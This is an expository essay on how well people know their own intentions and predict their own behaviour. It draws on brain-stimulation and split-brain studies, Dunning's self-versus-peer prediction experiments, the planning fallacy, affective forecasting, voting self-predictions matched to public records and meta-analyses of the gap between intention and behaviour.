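The weaker current made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot when it was applied to the right parietal cortex, and to move their lips or talk when it was applied to the left. Discover's report on the study quotes a 76-year-old man who, asked whether he had moved, replied, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." After a stronger pulse, a 42-year-old man exclaimed that his hand had moved. Desmurget suggested that the stronger current had activated areas that simulate how a movement should unfold, and that sensory feedback would normally confirm the simulation. His explanation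 resembles the one for why some stroke patients think they have moved a paralysed arm.

Desmurget and colleagues described the patients' wishes as intentions, but there is no sign that the 76-year-old had decided to roll his tongue. He may have felt only an urge, like the urge to cough that people resist at a concert. He said that he wanted to move and that he hadn't moved, and both statements seem to have been accurate. But he couldn't have discovered by introspection that an electrode had caused the wish.

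The premotor result is harder to explain. People usually notice when someone else lifts their arm for them, even though they didn't intend the movement, so the absence of an intention doesn't seem enough to explain why these patients firmly denied having moved. The current may also have interfered with their sense of the movement.

Stimulating the supplementary motor area, near the front of the brain, has produced somewhat different results. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes work by Fried and colleagues in which a weak current there gave people an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger one made the corresponding muscles contract. A later article in The Psychologist quotes the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard as saying that the next question to answer was how the frontal and parietal experiences differ.

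*Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2010) reports that magnetic pulses over part of the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement, although pulses over motor and premotor areas did. The experiment differed from Desmurget's in three ways. It stimulated a mostly different parietal site, did so for half a second instead of four seconds, and tested for sensations of moving rather than wishes to move. One of Desmurget's patients had been stimulated near the 2010 study's parietal site, but he had a tumour nearby, which might have reorganised that part of his brain.

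### What so few patients can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. If a man says his hand has moved while his muscles show no activity, then feeling that one has moved doesn't guarantee that one has. The case of P.S. similarly shows that a person can fluently explain his action without having the information that caused it. Testing a hundred more patients would make researchers more confident in the observations but wouldn't change the conclusion.

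These cases can't show how often healthy people misreport their intentions and movements. Fotopoulou and colleagues compared four patients who denied their paralysis with four who didn't, so the equal split doesn't even indicate how common denial is after a stroke. P.S. was unusual even among split-brain patients, and LeDoux and colleagues said his case showed what can exist, not what normally does. His seizures had begun in the left side of his brain when he was about two, and his right hemisphere had far more language than researchers had seen in other patients.

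Small numbers of trials also make it hard to measure how badly a patient is affected. NR, another patient in the 2025 study, named three of the five objects placed in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues counted this as no better than chance, because someone with a one-in-five chance of naming each object would get at least three right about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. But NR may well have had some ability to name the objects, and five were too few to tell.

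Healthy people might still make similar mistakes for similar reasons. To find out how often, researchers would have to test ordinary people not selected for making such mistakes, and count correct reports as well as false ones. They would also need to ask about longer periods, since most of these patients described something that had happened a few seconds earlier.

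## Experiments comparing people's self-predictions with what they did

People typically say they are more likely than their peers to do something kind or generous. They can't all be right, but they may be overestimating themselves, or they may judge themselves accurately and underestimate their peers. To find out which, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with what people did.

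A survey that only asks people to compare themselves with others can't show whether they are wrong about themselves, their peers or both. *I Eat Healthier Than You* makes this point about people's claims to eat better than their peers. *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse* reports a survey in which about a thousand people rated how far they and their peers had limited their behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic to avoid infecting others. They gave themselves 5.2 on average and their peers 3.4, but there was no record of what anyone did.

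### Daffodils, a game and an election

Before a charity sale for the American Cancer Society, students said whether they would buy a daffodil and what percentage of their peers would. Five weeks later, according to the journalist Benedict Carey, the researchers found out how many of the same students had bought one. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results alongside those of two similar studies:

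| Behaviour | Predicted for self | Predicted for peers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the election study, each peer judged a particular student from a few facts about her. Self-predictions were too high by 40, 23 and 29 percentage points, while predictions about peers were too high by only 13, 3 and 6. Epley and Dunning concluded that people think too well of themselves rather than too badly of others. They also found that people more readily used information about how most people behave when predicting someone else's behavior than when predicting their own.

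This comparison probably favours the peer predictions too much. The students seem to have answered yes or no about themselves but given a percentage for their peers. Manski showed that yes-or-no answers can look badly biased even when people know their own chances exactly. With 83% saying yes, the actual rate could be as low as 41.5%, so the 43% who bought daffodils is just within Manski's limits. The rates for the game and the election are well within them.

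The figures in the table can't rule out perfect self-knowledge as an explanation for the daffodil results, though it would still be a strange one. It would require that 50% to 52% of those who said yes bought a daffodil, and that fewer than one in ten of those who said no did. Wording can also affect predictions about other people. *Deciding to simulate* notes that people may answer differently when asked to choose on someone's behalf, to say what that person would choose, or to say what that person should choose.

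### Helping to pick up a jigsaw puzzle

Emily Balcetis and Dunning avoided the problem by asking students how likely they would be to help if a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces during an experiment. In one version of the scenario the student was alone, and in the other she was in a group of three. The researchers then staged the accident with other students.

| | Alone | In a group |
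|---|---|---|
| Predicted for self | about 90% | about 90% |
| Predicted for peers | 72% | 50% |
| Actually helped | 50% | 23% |

People in a group often wait to see what the others do, so everyone may sit still. The students expected this to affect their peers but not themselves. They predicted a fall of 22 points for their peers, and the actual fall was 27.

Their predictions about peers were still too high, by 22 points for someone alone and 27 for someone in a group. They understood what would make other students less helpful, but overestimated how helpful students were to begin with. Dunning's general claim that people predict their peers accurately seems too strong here, although the students' self-predictions were much less accurate, off by about 40 and 67 points.

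*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes similar results that Balcetis and Dunning found for two other influences. Students put in a bad mood by boring videos gave 23% less to charity, and students who could stay anonymous cheated more on a quiz they marked themselves. People making predictions expected both influences to affect their peers, though less than they actually did, and expected neither to affect their own behaviour.

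Such a mistake can lead people to turn down useful help. Dunning describes a study of a service that gave people saving tips and monitored their spending. People expected it to make almost no difference to whether they kept to their own budgets, because they thought what mattered was how strongly they intended to save. They thought it would make others about 17% more likely to succeed, and in a random trial the real figure was about 11%. (Economists have looked for similar optimism in the gym contracts people choose.)

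Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism", meaning people exempt themselves from rules they correctly apply to others. In 2010, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler reported that people also consider their own lives less predictable than other people's. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* repeated one of their experiments. In a version with 424 participants, people rated their own future decisions as less predictable than those of someone close to them, by a little under half a standard deviation. For past decisions, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

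Students who gave themselves a 90% chance of helping with the jigsaw were making an extreme forecast, which people who really thought their future was hard to predict should avoid. They may have thought that because their behaviour depended on their own choices, they could predict it fairly well but others could not.

### What a stranger can predict from five facts

Self-predictions of voting might still discriminate well despite their bias. In one of the voting studies, the correlation between people's predictions and whether they voted was 0.51. Peers who knew five facts about each person did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48. (Rogers and Aida examine the same question with 29,403 interviews matched to public voting records in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote*.)

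The facts given to the peers included how interested the person was in the election and how pleased she would be if her candidate won. She had supplied these facts herself, partly by reporting her own feelings. The result shows that she used this information little better than a stranger did. It doesn't show that a stranger could have predicted her voting as well without it, or that people know nothing about their own future voting that a stranger couldn't know.

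Nor do the two correlations show whether a forecaster would benefit from having both predictions. That depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the self-predictions and the peer predictions. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their separate correlations with voting, the correlation *R* of the best weighted combination with voting is:

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*²)

With *r*₁ = 0.51 and *r*₂ = 0.48, a *ρ* of 0.5 would give a combined correlation of about 0.57, so the person and the stranger would each be adding something the other had missed. If *ρ* were 0.9, the combined correlation would stay at about 0.51, and asking the stranger as well as the person would add almost nothing.

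People who know someone well can sometimes predict her future more accurately than she can. Dunning cites studies in which roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last better than the student did, and supervisors and peers predicted surgical residents' final exam performance better than the residents did. The student has seen the couple argue just as her roommate has, so her prediction is more likely to be worse because of how she weighs what she knows, perhaps because she wants the relationship to last.

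Besides bias and discrimination, experiments can also test whether people's confidence in their predictions matches their accuracy. In 1990, Robert Vallone and colleagues asked students to predict events in their own lives, such as whether they would drop a course, and to say how sure they were. The students were overconfident, and even the predictions they called certain were wrong about 15% of the time.

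### How people weigh their intentions

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that when people predict their own behavior, they start from the strength of their present intention and adjust too little for everything else that affects whether they act. When Ruth predicts whether she will give blood next month, for example, the easiest thing for her to consider is how strongly she intends to.

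In one experiment, researchers asked people whether they would take part in a later online survey for a student's research project. They told some participants that their help was crucial to the project and others only that it would be helpful. Those told it was crucial had stronger intentions and predicted that they were more likely to take part, but they were hardly more likely to do so. A reminder just before the survey barely affected predictions but substantially increased participation. People's predictions therefore gave too much weight to the strength of their intentions and too little to the reminder.

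In later work, the same group interviewed 211 shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project. The shoppers gave the probability that they would finish within 30 days, and nearly two-thirds said 100%, meaning they were certain. Of the 130 the researchers reached a month later, 75% had finished, compared with an average prediction of 92%. Among those who had been certain, 15% had not finished, about the same failure rate as in Vallone's study.

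The group also telephoned people in Ontario and asked about a project or leisure activity that they had not begun but hoped to complete within three months. The average forecast was 67%, but only 31% of the 266 people who completed the follow-up had finished. These people gave probabilities, so Manski's point about yes-or-no answers can't explain the gap. Lying is unlikely to explain it either, since people would have more reason to claim they had finished than to deny it.

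One explanation is that people forget about obstacles. To test this, the researchers asked some people, before they made their forecasts, to rate how likely it was that difficulties or other demands on their time would get in the way. Their forecasts were no lower than other people's. People also didn't seem to play down the obstacles they thought of. The telephone respondents rated the impact of obstacles at 5.8 on a ten-point scale beforehand and 6.0 afterwards. A statistical model that combined forecasts with ratings of obstacles predicted outcomes no better than the forecasts alone.

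In a third study, students read lists of things that might prevent them from giving blood, such as being too busy, and things that might help, such as going with friends. They became more willing to agree that obstacles could affect them, but their forecasts didn't change, and they relied on their intentions as much as before.

These results suggest that people allow reasonably well for the obstacles they can name, but not enough for how often even strong intentions fail for reasons nobody foresees. The students who expected to help with the jigsaw may also have failed for an unforeseen reason, because few people would expect the presence of two others to stop them from picking up puzzle pieces.

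If people give intentions too much weight, their forecasts should rise more steeply with the strength of their intentions than their behaviour does. The telephone survey found this pattern among shoppers. Those who rated their intention at the maximum predicted a 97% chance of finishing, and 79% finished. The rest predicted a 73% chance, and 63% finished. The groups therefore differed by 24 points in their forecasts and 16 points in their outcomes, but the second group had only 27 shoppers, so the mismatch between those two figures could be due to chance.

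Overweighting intentions alone should also make people with weak intentions too pessimistic. But the less committed shoppers were too optimistic by 10 points. They had just bought the paint, so their intentions can't have been very weak. Wishful thinking may also have played a part, though the researchers thought they could explain their results without it.

The interviewers asked shoppers how likely they were to finish and, separately, how strongly they intended to. The forecasts correlated 0.36 with whether the shoppers finished, compared with 0.22 for the intention ratings, so the shoppers weren't simply answering the same question twice. This is some evidence against the reading Marušić might give, that a shopper who answered "100%" was announcing a resolution rather than estimating the odds.

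Dunning describes experiments with Erik Helzer in which students predicting their own exam scores gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for. When predicting someone else's score, they relied more on that person's past results, which was a better method. People may judge their own morality in a similar way. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* summarises research by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley in which people judged themselves partly by their good intentions. Those who most readily suspected their own motives showed the smallest tendency to think themselves more moral than others. This tendency was also weaker for good acts than for bad ones, so people may be surer that they would never do something terrible than that they would do something admirable.

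### Finishing later than planned

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied it among students finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students predicted that they would submit in 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted. They also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. This averaged 48.6 days, and only about half finished by their own worst-case date. The averages exclude four other students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

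Students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor could therefore have used the forecasts to estimate the order in which students would finish, but not to predict when each thesis would arrive.

Students might give optimistic dates they don't believe in order to impress the interviewer. Buehler and colleagues therefore asked other students about tasks for the coming week, and told some of them that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% sure they would finish their academic work by the date they gave, but they finished only 37% of it by then. Many seem to have worked to the deadline instead. Students with a deadline predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days on average, but took 11.0, and the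 work was due after 12.9.

In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their remarks concerned their plans, 7% past experience, and 3% problems that might arise. One student expected to do fieldwork in the late afternoon and so probably finish at about seven. What people say as they think is an incomplete record of how they reach a forecast. For example, these students' predictions closely tracked their deadlines, although they hardly mentioned them.

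The researchers then tried to make students use their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students first recalled when they usually finished such assignments. Others also described how they might finish this assignment at their usual time. The computer recorded when they finished.

| | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
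|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about the past | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering past experiences alone didn't help. Connecting them to the present task removed the average tendency to underestimate completion times, but individual predictions were no more accurate because more students now overestimated. The exercise would therefore help someone schedule a hundred assignments without helping a student predict when she would finish her own.

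Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, reported more encouraging results from a correlational study and an experiment. People predicted themselves better when they considered how often they had done something before and their own dispositions. The difference may depend on how closely the past resembles the present. Buehler's students said they typically finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this short exercise much earlier, so predictions based on their usual habits would have been far too pessimistic.

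That also helps to explain why outside observers did no better. Each observer received a student's forecast and deadline, along with the student's plans, account of past assignments, or both. The observers thought much more than the students had about past experience and possible problems. On average, the students underestimated how long they would take, predicting 5.5 days when they took 6.8, while the observers overestimated it at 8.5. The observers' individual predictions were off by an average of 2.7 days and the students' by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. So observers aren't always more accurate, even about the average.

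Repeated feedback doesn't necessarily correct overconfidence. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and saw the actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their results without bias, but still made overconfident predictions. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* found that students with low grades didn't become less confident after doing worse than they had predicted. People can intend to do well in a bridge session or an exam without being able to, so these errors may have more to do with ability than with keeping to a plan.

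*Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* (2025) provides evidence, at least for programming, against the explanation that people underestimate future tasks because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. Students who estimated how long they had worked on an assignment overestimated 79% of the time, usually by 45% or more. However, a student may correctly expect an essay to take six hours of work and still be wrong about the date she will finish it.

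### Predicting one's own feelings

Deciding to go to a party doesn't tell people how they will feel there. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have argued that people commonly overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, an error they call the impact bias. People usually know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, and err mainly about the strength and duration of their feelings.

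People can also be wrong about what will influence their feelings. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) reports that photography students expected that being able to change their minds about which prints to keep would not affect how much they liked them, but those who could change their minds liked their prints less. People in the jigsaw experiment also overlooked an influence on themselves.

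The size of the impact bias is more controversial. Suppose a researcher asks a voter how happy she will feel in general a week after her candidate wins. She may take this to mean how happy she will feel when she thinks about the result. A week after the win, the researcher asks how happy she is without mentioning the election, and she answers while thinking about her cold. Her forecast will look exaggerated even if the result pleases her exactly as much as she expected.

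Critics of the impact bias found that people accurately predicted the intensity of their feelings about an event, and overestimated it only when the later question didn't mention the event. Most people had misread the question about their feelings in general, and clarifying it significantly reduced the overestimate. Wilson and Gilbert rejected the criticism in a 2013 reply.

The critics seem right that a researcher should ask the same question before and after the event. Their explanation fits the photography students less well, because they judged how much they liked particular prints both times. It also doesn't show that people correctly predict how long a feeling will last.

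People may also interpret a rating scale differently when they make a prediction than when they later report how they feel. A woman might predict that having a child will raise her happiness to 90 out of 100, and later report 75 because parenthood has changed what she thinks 100 would feel like. She might also be more disappointed by a hard week because she had predicted that she would love being a parent.

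Some prediction errors persist even when people remember their experience correctly. In a 2003 experiment by Nathan Novemsky and Rebecca Ratner, people found that their enjoyment of a jellybean didn't depend on whether the one before it had tasted better or worse. They remembered this, but still expected their enjoyment of ice cream and songs to depend on what came before.

People also misjudge how others feel. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* describes a study in which students in the American Midwest thought that students in California must be much happier because of the climate, although the two groups reported being equally satisfied. Friends may therefore be less useful for predicting how someone will feel than for predicting whether that person will vote.

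### Students, children on Mallorca and private traits

Most of these experiments used North American students, who may have unusually little experience of keeping to plans, but the hardware shoppers and the people in the telephone survey were also too optimistic. In the survey, people aged 40 and over overestimated their chances by 38 points and younger people by 33, so experience doesn't seem to have helped.

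Culture may affect how accurately people predict their own behaviour. Dunning describes a study at a summer school on Mallorca in which children predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, then had the chance to give them a week later. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' behaviour accurately. Dunning suggests that people in individualist cultures learn to think of behaviour as a product of personal will. This fits the idea that people overweight their intentions, but the children also differed in language, schooling and distance from home, and behaviour during one week at a summer school is limited evidence about a culture.

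The behaviours in these studies were also mostly visible to others and reflected well on whoever did them. The psychologist Simine Vazire studies when people know themselves better than others do. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she describes comparing how accurately people judge their own personality with how accurately their friends and family judge it. She thinks strong motives distort how people see themselves, though not always in a flattering direction.

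Simine Vazire argued that people should be better than their friends at judging their own traits when others can't easily see them, such as anxiety, and that friends should be better at judging traits that people badly want to have, such as intelligence. In a 2010 study, she compared people's ratings of themselves, and ratings of them by friends and strangers, with their test results and their behaviour in the laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, friends were the best judges of their intelligence, and all three groups were about equally good at judging how outgoing they were.

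People can know that they are anxious without knowing what they will do about it. Ruth may know better than any of her friends how much she dreads Tom's party, and using that knowledge could make her forecast better than theirs. But if she leaves the dread out of her forecast because she has firmly decided to go, her friends may predict her better without knowing about it, because they remember what she did about the last four parties.

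## Surveys of intentions checked against later behaviour

American states keep public records of who voted in each election, though not of whom they voted for. Researchers can therefore compare what thousands of people say they will do with what they did in the last election. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 telephone interviews to these records. The interviews came from five surveys before the 2008 presidential election, one before a 2009 election in New Jersey, and one before Wisconsin's 2011 elections on whether to recall state senators.

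### Voters who said no and voted anyway

The table gives the percentage of people who voted, by what they had told the interviewer.

| Answer | President, 2008 | New Jersey, 2009 | Wisconsin, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm yes | 86.7% | 45.8% | 82.7% |
| Probably | 74.4% | not offered | 59.6% |
| 50-50 | 66.7% | not offered | 45.3% |
| Will not vote | 54.7% | 29.3% | 39.5% |
| Don't know | 76.3% | 42.4% | 51.1% |
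| Everyone | 84.1% | 41.5% | 75.1% |

A firm yes means an answer of "almost certain" in the 2008 survey, "yes" in New Jersey and "definitely" in Wisconsin. The fourth row includes only people who said outright that they would not vote.

Pollsters have long known that some people who promise to vote do not. More surprisingly, over half of those who said in 2008 that they would not vote ended up voting. That group included only 201 people, but the New Jersey figure is based on 3,149 people and the Wisconsin figure on 473.

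The two kinds of error can cancel out. In 2008, 84.1% of the sample said they were almost certain to vote, and the same percentage voted. A pollster who compared only these totals would have found no bias, even though about 1,230 of the people who were almost certain did not vote and about the same number of the others did.

New Jersey's low figures partly reflect whom the callers telephoned. They chose Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, many of whom probably turned out only for presidential elections. The callers also said that the call was meant to encourage voting, which gave people an obvious reason to say they would vote.

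Some people may have said no to get rid of the interviewer. Rogers and Aida doubt this, because turnout in 2008 would then have been unusually high among people who said no, and it was lower than the 66.7% among those who said 50-50. But if only some of the people who said no were being evasive, they could have raised the group's turnout well above that of people who answered sincerely and still left it below 66.7%.

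Past voting predicted turnout better than people's own answers did. The next table compares people who said they would definitely vote but had voted in neither of two earlier elections with people who said they would not vote but had voted in both.

| Election | Said yes, had voted in neither | Said no, had voted in both |
|---|---|---|
| President, 2008 | 64.8% voted | 75.7% voted |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 39.8% voted | 66.4% voted |
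| Wisconsin, 2011 | 56.3% voted | 81.8% voted |

In every election, the regular voters who said no were more likely to vote than the non-voters who said yes.

People's answers still explained some of the variation in turnout that their voting records did not. After allowing for age and gender, Rogers and Aida found that the answers explained 4.0% of the variation in 2008, past voting 10.8%, and the two together 12.3%. For Wisconsin, the figures were 13.6%, 18.1% and 22.1%. The title's "hardly predicts" seems too harsh for Wisconsin. Among people there with no record of voting in the two earlier elections, 56.3% of those who said they would "definitely" vote did so, compared with 16.0% of those who said they would not.

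Reminding people of their own record did not improve their predictions in a Wisconsin survey. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample whether they had voted in an election that April before asking about the coming one, and asked the other half in the reverse order. About 80% remembered correctly, and predictions were correct for 80.4% of those asked about the past first and 80.3% of the others. Buehler's students likewise gained nothing from recalling past assignments until they connected them to the present one. The voters may not have made that connection, or they may already have had their record in mind and given it too little weight. Predictions also did not become more accurate over the five months before the 2008 election, so a lack of late news about the campaign doesn't seem to explain the errors.

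Strangers can partly predict over the telephone who will follow through on a stated intention to vote. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers reports that campaign callers rated how likely people were to vote after hearing them say they would. People rated "100% likely" were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. In a second study, the callers' accuracy seemed to depend on nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. If so, some people who said they would vote had doubts they didn't express, and their answers were less accurate than their self-knowledge.

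The phrase "misleadingly unbiased" in the 2013 paper's title refers to the make-up of the electorate. Actual voters in 2008 were older than non-voters, more often White and more often registered with a party. People who said they would vote hardly differed in these ways from people who said they wouldn't. One reason is that 17.9% of people not registered with a party said they would vote and then didn't, compared with 10.0% of those who were registered with one. A pollster who interviews only self-described likely voters will therefore misjudge both who will vote and how many will.

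### What a correlation of 0.53 implies

Psychologists have collected similar evidence about many other behaviours. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier reviews covering 422 studies and 82,107 people, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did. Intentions therefore accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared). *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) also gives Sheeran's figures for exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of people who intended to act didn't, while 7% of those who didn't intend to act did.

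The 7% is far below the share of self-declared non-voters who voted. Friends and campaigners urge people to vote on a particular day, whereas hardly anybody attends a cancer screening without having meant to. Rogers and Aida suggest that people who said they wouldn't vote failed to foresee this kind of pressure to vote. Self-declared non-voters were most likely to vote in 2008, the most exciting of the three elections, but the surveys differed in too many ways for this to test the explanation.

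Recent figures for exercise are similar. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite an estimate that 46% of people who intend to exercise do not follow through. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 exercise studies, with 47,548 participants in total, and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so later.

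Other recent figures need more careful interpretation. *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination* (2026) surveyed 547 health workers and reports that 30% of those who intended to have a flu vaccine had not had one, while 13% of those who did not intend to had. But the single survey compared workers' intentions with their vaccination in the previous season. A worker who missed last year's vaccine and intends to have this year's would be counted as not following through before she had a chance to act. Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, criticise a study of nearly 8,000 people for describing its results as motivating action when it had measured intentions.

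None of these correlations shows what would happen if someone's intention changed. A woman who has jogged for years probably intends to jog next week and probably will, but a neighbour persuaded to form the same intention would lack her habit. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, the treated groups' intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary) and their behaviour changed by 0.36.

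Reviewers usually take this as a sign that intentions control behaviour less than the correlations suggest. Yet a correlation of 0.53 already implies a change of about this size. If the whole relation were causal, a rise of one standard deviation in intention would bring a rise of 0.53 in behaviour, so

0.53 × 0.66 ≈ 0.35

Much of the disappointment may therefore come from calling a correlation of 0.53 "large" and then expecting behaviour to follow intention closely. The agreement between 0.35 and 0.36 could be partly luck, because the experiments and surveys covered different behaviours, and a treatment that strengthens intentions may also teach people how to act on them. The result may not hold for every behaviour, since McDermott (2016) contrasts it with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau.

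People often can't do what they intend, and the experiments showed a smaller effect on behaviour when people had little control over it. People also forget their intentions. In one study that Prestwich and colleagues describe, 70% of the women who had intended to examine their breasts but didn't do so said they had forgotten. Nisbett and Wilson taught psychologists to distrust such after-the-fact explanations, and "I forgot" is easier to say than "I didn't want to". *The Intention-Behavior Gap* describes better evidence from a laboratory experiment. After a delay of only five seconds, 8% of healthy young people forgot to do what they had intended, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Habits also weaken the link between intention and behaviour, because a familiar place or time of day can set off a routine whatever the person intends.

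Many people counted as failing to act on an intention may have dropped it before the time came to act. Jekauc and colleagues cite studies in which between half and 71% of the variation in intentions to exercise occurred within the same person over time rather than between people. If researchers ask about intentions only in January and check behaviour in June, they will count a change of mind as a failure to act. Their question may also not match the behaviour they measure. For instance, they may ask whether people intend to exercise regularly for six months and then count their minutes of exercise in the past week. Jekauc and colleagues would rather ask someone each day from Monday whether she intends to go to Friday's fitness class, and then check whether she goes. This would separate people who changed their minds on Wednesday from those who still intended to go when asked on Friday morning.

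### How large a gap perfect self-knowledge allows

Even a well-matched question would leave a gap between intention and behaviour if people had to answer yes or no. Manski's limits show how large it could be. As with the blood drive, if everyone knows her own chance exactly and gives the likelier answer, at least half of those who say yes will act, and at most half of those who say no. With 70% saying yes, taking both groups at their extremes gives:

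lowest rate = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35

highest rate = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

More generally, if *Y* is the share of people who say yes, the share who later act must lie between *Y*/2 and *Y*/2 + 1/2. If 70% say yes and 40% act, it may be that nobody was wrong about herself, and that the difference came from events after the interview.

The New Jersey survey seems at first to pass this test. Of the people who gave a definite answer, 74% said yes, so turnout could have been anywhere from 37% to 87%, and it was 41%. But fewer than half of those who said yes voted, 45.8% of 8,798 people, which is too far below 50% to be chance. (In 2008, 54.7% of those who said no voted, but with only 201 people that could be chance.)

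The limits also apply within any group of people who share a fact they know about themselves, and most people know whether they voted last time. At most half of the regular voters who said they would not vote should therefore have voted, but in all three elections more than half did (66% to 82%). These groups had 70 to 122 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

That still doesn't prove that these voters misjudged themselves. In 2008 they were about 1% of those who had voted in both earlier elections, so a few dozen wrongly recorded answers could have produced the result. In Wisconsin they were about 4%, which is harder to explain by interviewers' mistakes. Rogers and Aida also suggest that some regular voters say they won't vote to express disgust with politics. The test can rule out the idea that everyone gave a sincere best guess, but it can't show which part of that idea was false.

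Manski applied his limits to two American surveys from the 1970s, with mixed results. Among young men, 80% of those who expected to be working a year later were, but only 16% of those who expected to be taking vocational courses were, far below the half that his limits required. Women, like the thesis students, were worse at predicting when than whether. Their answers about whether they would have more children fell within the limits, but their answers about when did not. Only 41% of those who intended to have their next child within two years had one in that time, as did 29% of those who intended to wait longer.

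### Asking for a probability

In the 1960s, the economist F. Thomas Juster found the same problem in surveys that asked households whether they intended to buy things such as cars. If 1,000 households each have a 20% chance of buying a car this year, all of them can truthfully say they don't intend to, yet about 200 will. Juster proposed instead asking each household for its chance of buying. If the answers are accurate, their average is the expected purchase rate, so there is no need to calculate limits on it.

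Manski noted that few surveys in 1989 asked people for probabilities, apparently because survey researchers thought ordinary people couldn't answer such questions sensibly. Some surveys offered "uncertain" as a third answer besides yes and no, but one respondent might use it for any chance between 40% and 60% and another for anything between 10% and 90%. When Manski (2004) reviewed the field, economists had been asking for probabilities increasingly often for about a decade.

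Asking people for probabilities removes an ambiguity but does not make them less optimistic. The hardware-store shoppers and the people telephoned in Ontario gave probabilities and were still too optimistic.

The 2008 voting question was partly a probability question, since it offered four degrees of likelihood. Turnout fell at each step from "almost certain" to "will not vote", so the answers were in the right order. But they were poor as probabilities, because two-thirds of the people who said 50-50 voted. A forecaster might correct for this by reading "50-50" as 67%, but in Wisconsin 45% of the people who gave that answer voted. The forecaster would need a separate correction for each kind of election.

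It also matters whether a survey question requires a prediction. A voter answering "For whom would you vote if the election were held today?" decides based on what she knows now, while a voter answering "For whom do you expect to vote?" predicts a decision she will make when she knows more. In Manski's example, a candidate is about to have a medical examination. A voter could prefer him today and still expect to vote for his rival, if she thinks he will probably turn out to be seriously ill.

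### Whether asking changes what people do

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman described what he called self-erasing errors of prediction. A person who overestimates her own generosity may later behave more generously because she made the prediction, which reduces the error. Sherman's proposed explanation was that people imagine the act when they predict it, then remember the imagined scene when the opportunity arises.

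*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of whether such questions change what people later do. In one test, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. The average effect across the tests was 0.24 standard deviations, or roughly 11 more people in every hundred for something half of people would do anyway.

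Researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. When Wood and colleagues estimated how many studies without an effect were missing and allowed for them, the average effect fell to 0.15. The effect was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them. Questions asking for a prediction had a larger effect (0.29) than questions about intentions (0.12), but the difference could have been due to chance. They found little support for any of the leading explanations. For example, if the effect came from imagining the act, it should have been larger for acts that were easier to imagine, but it was smaller.

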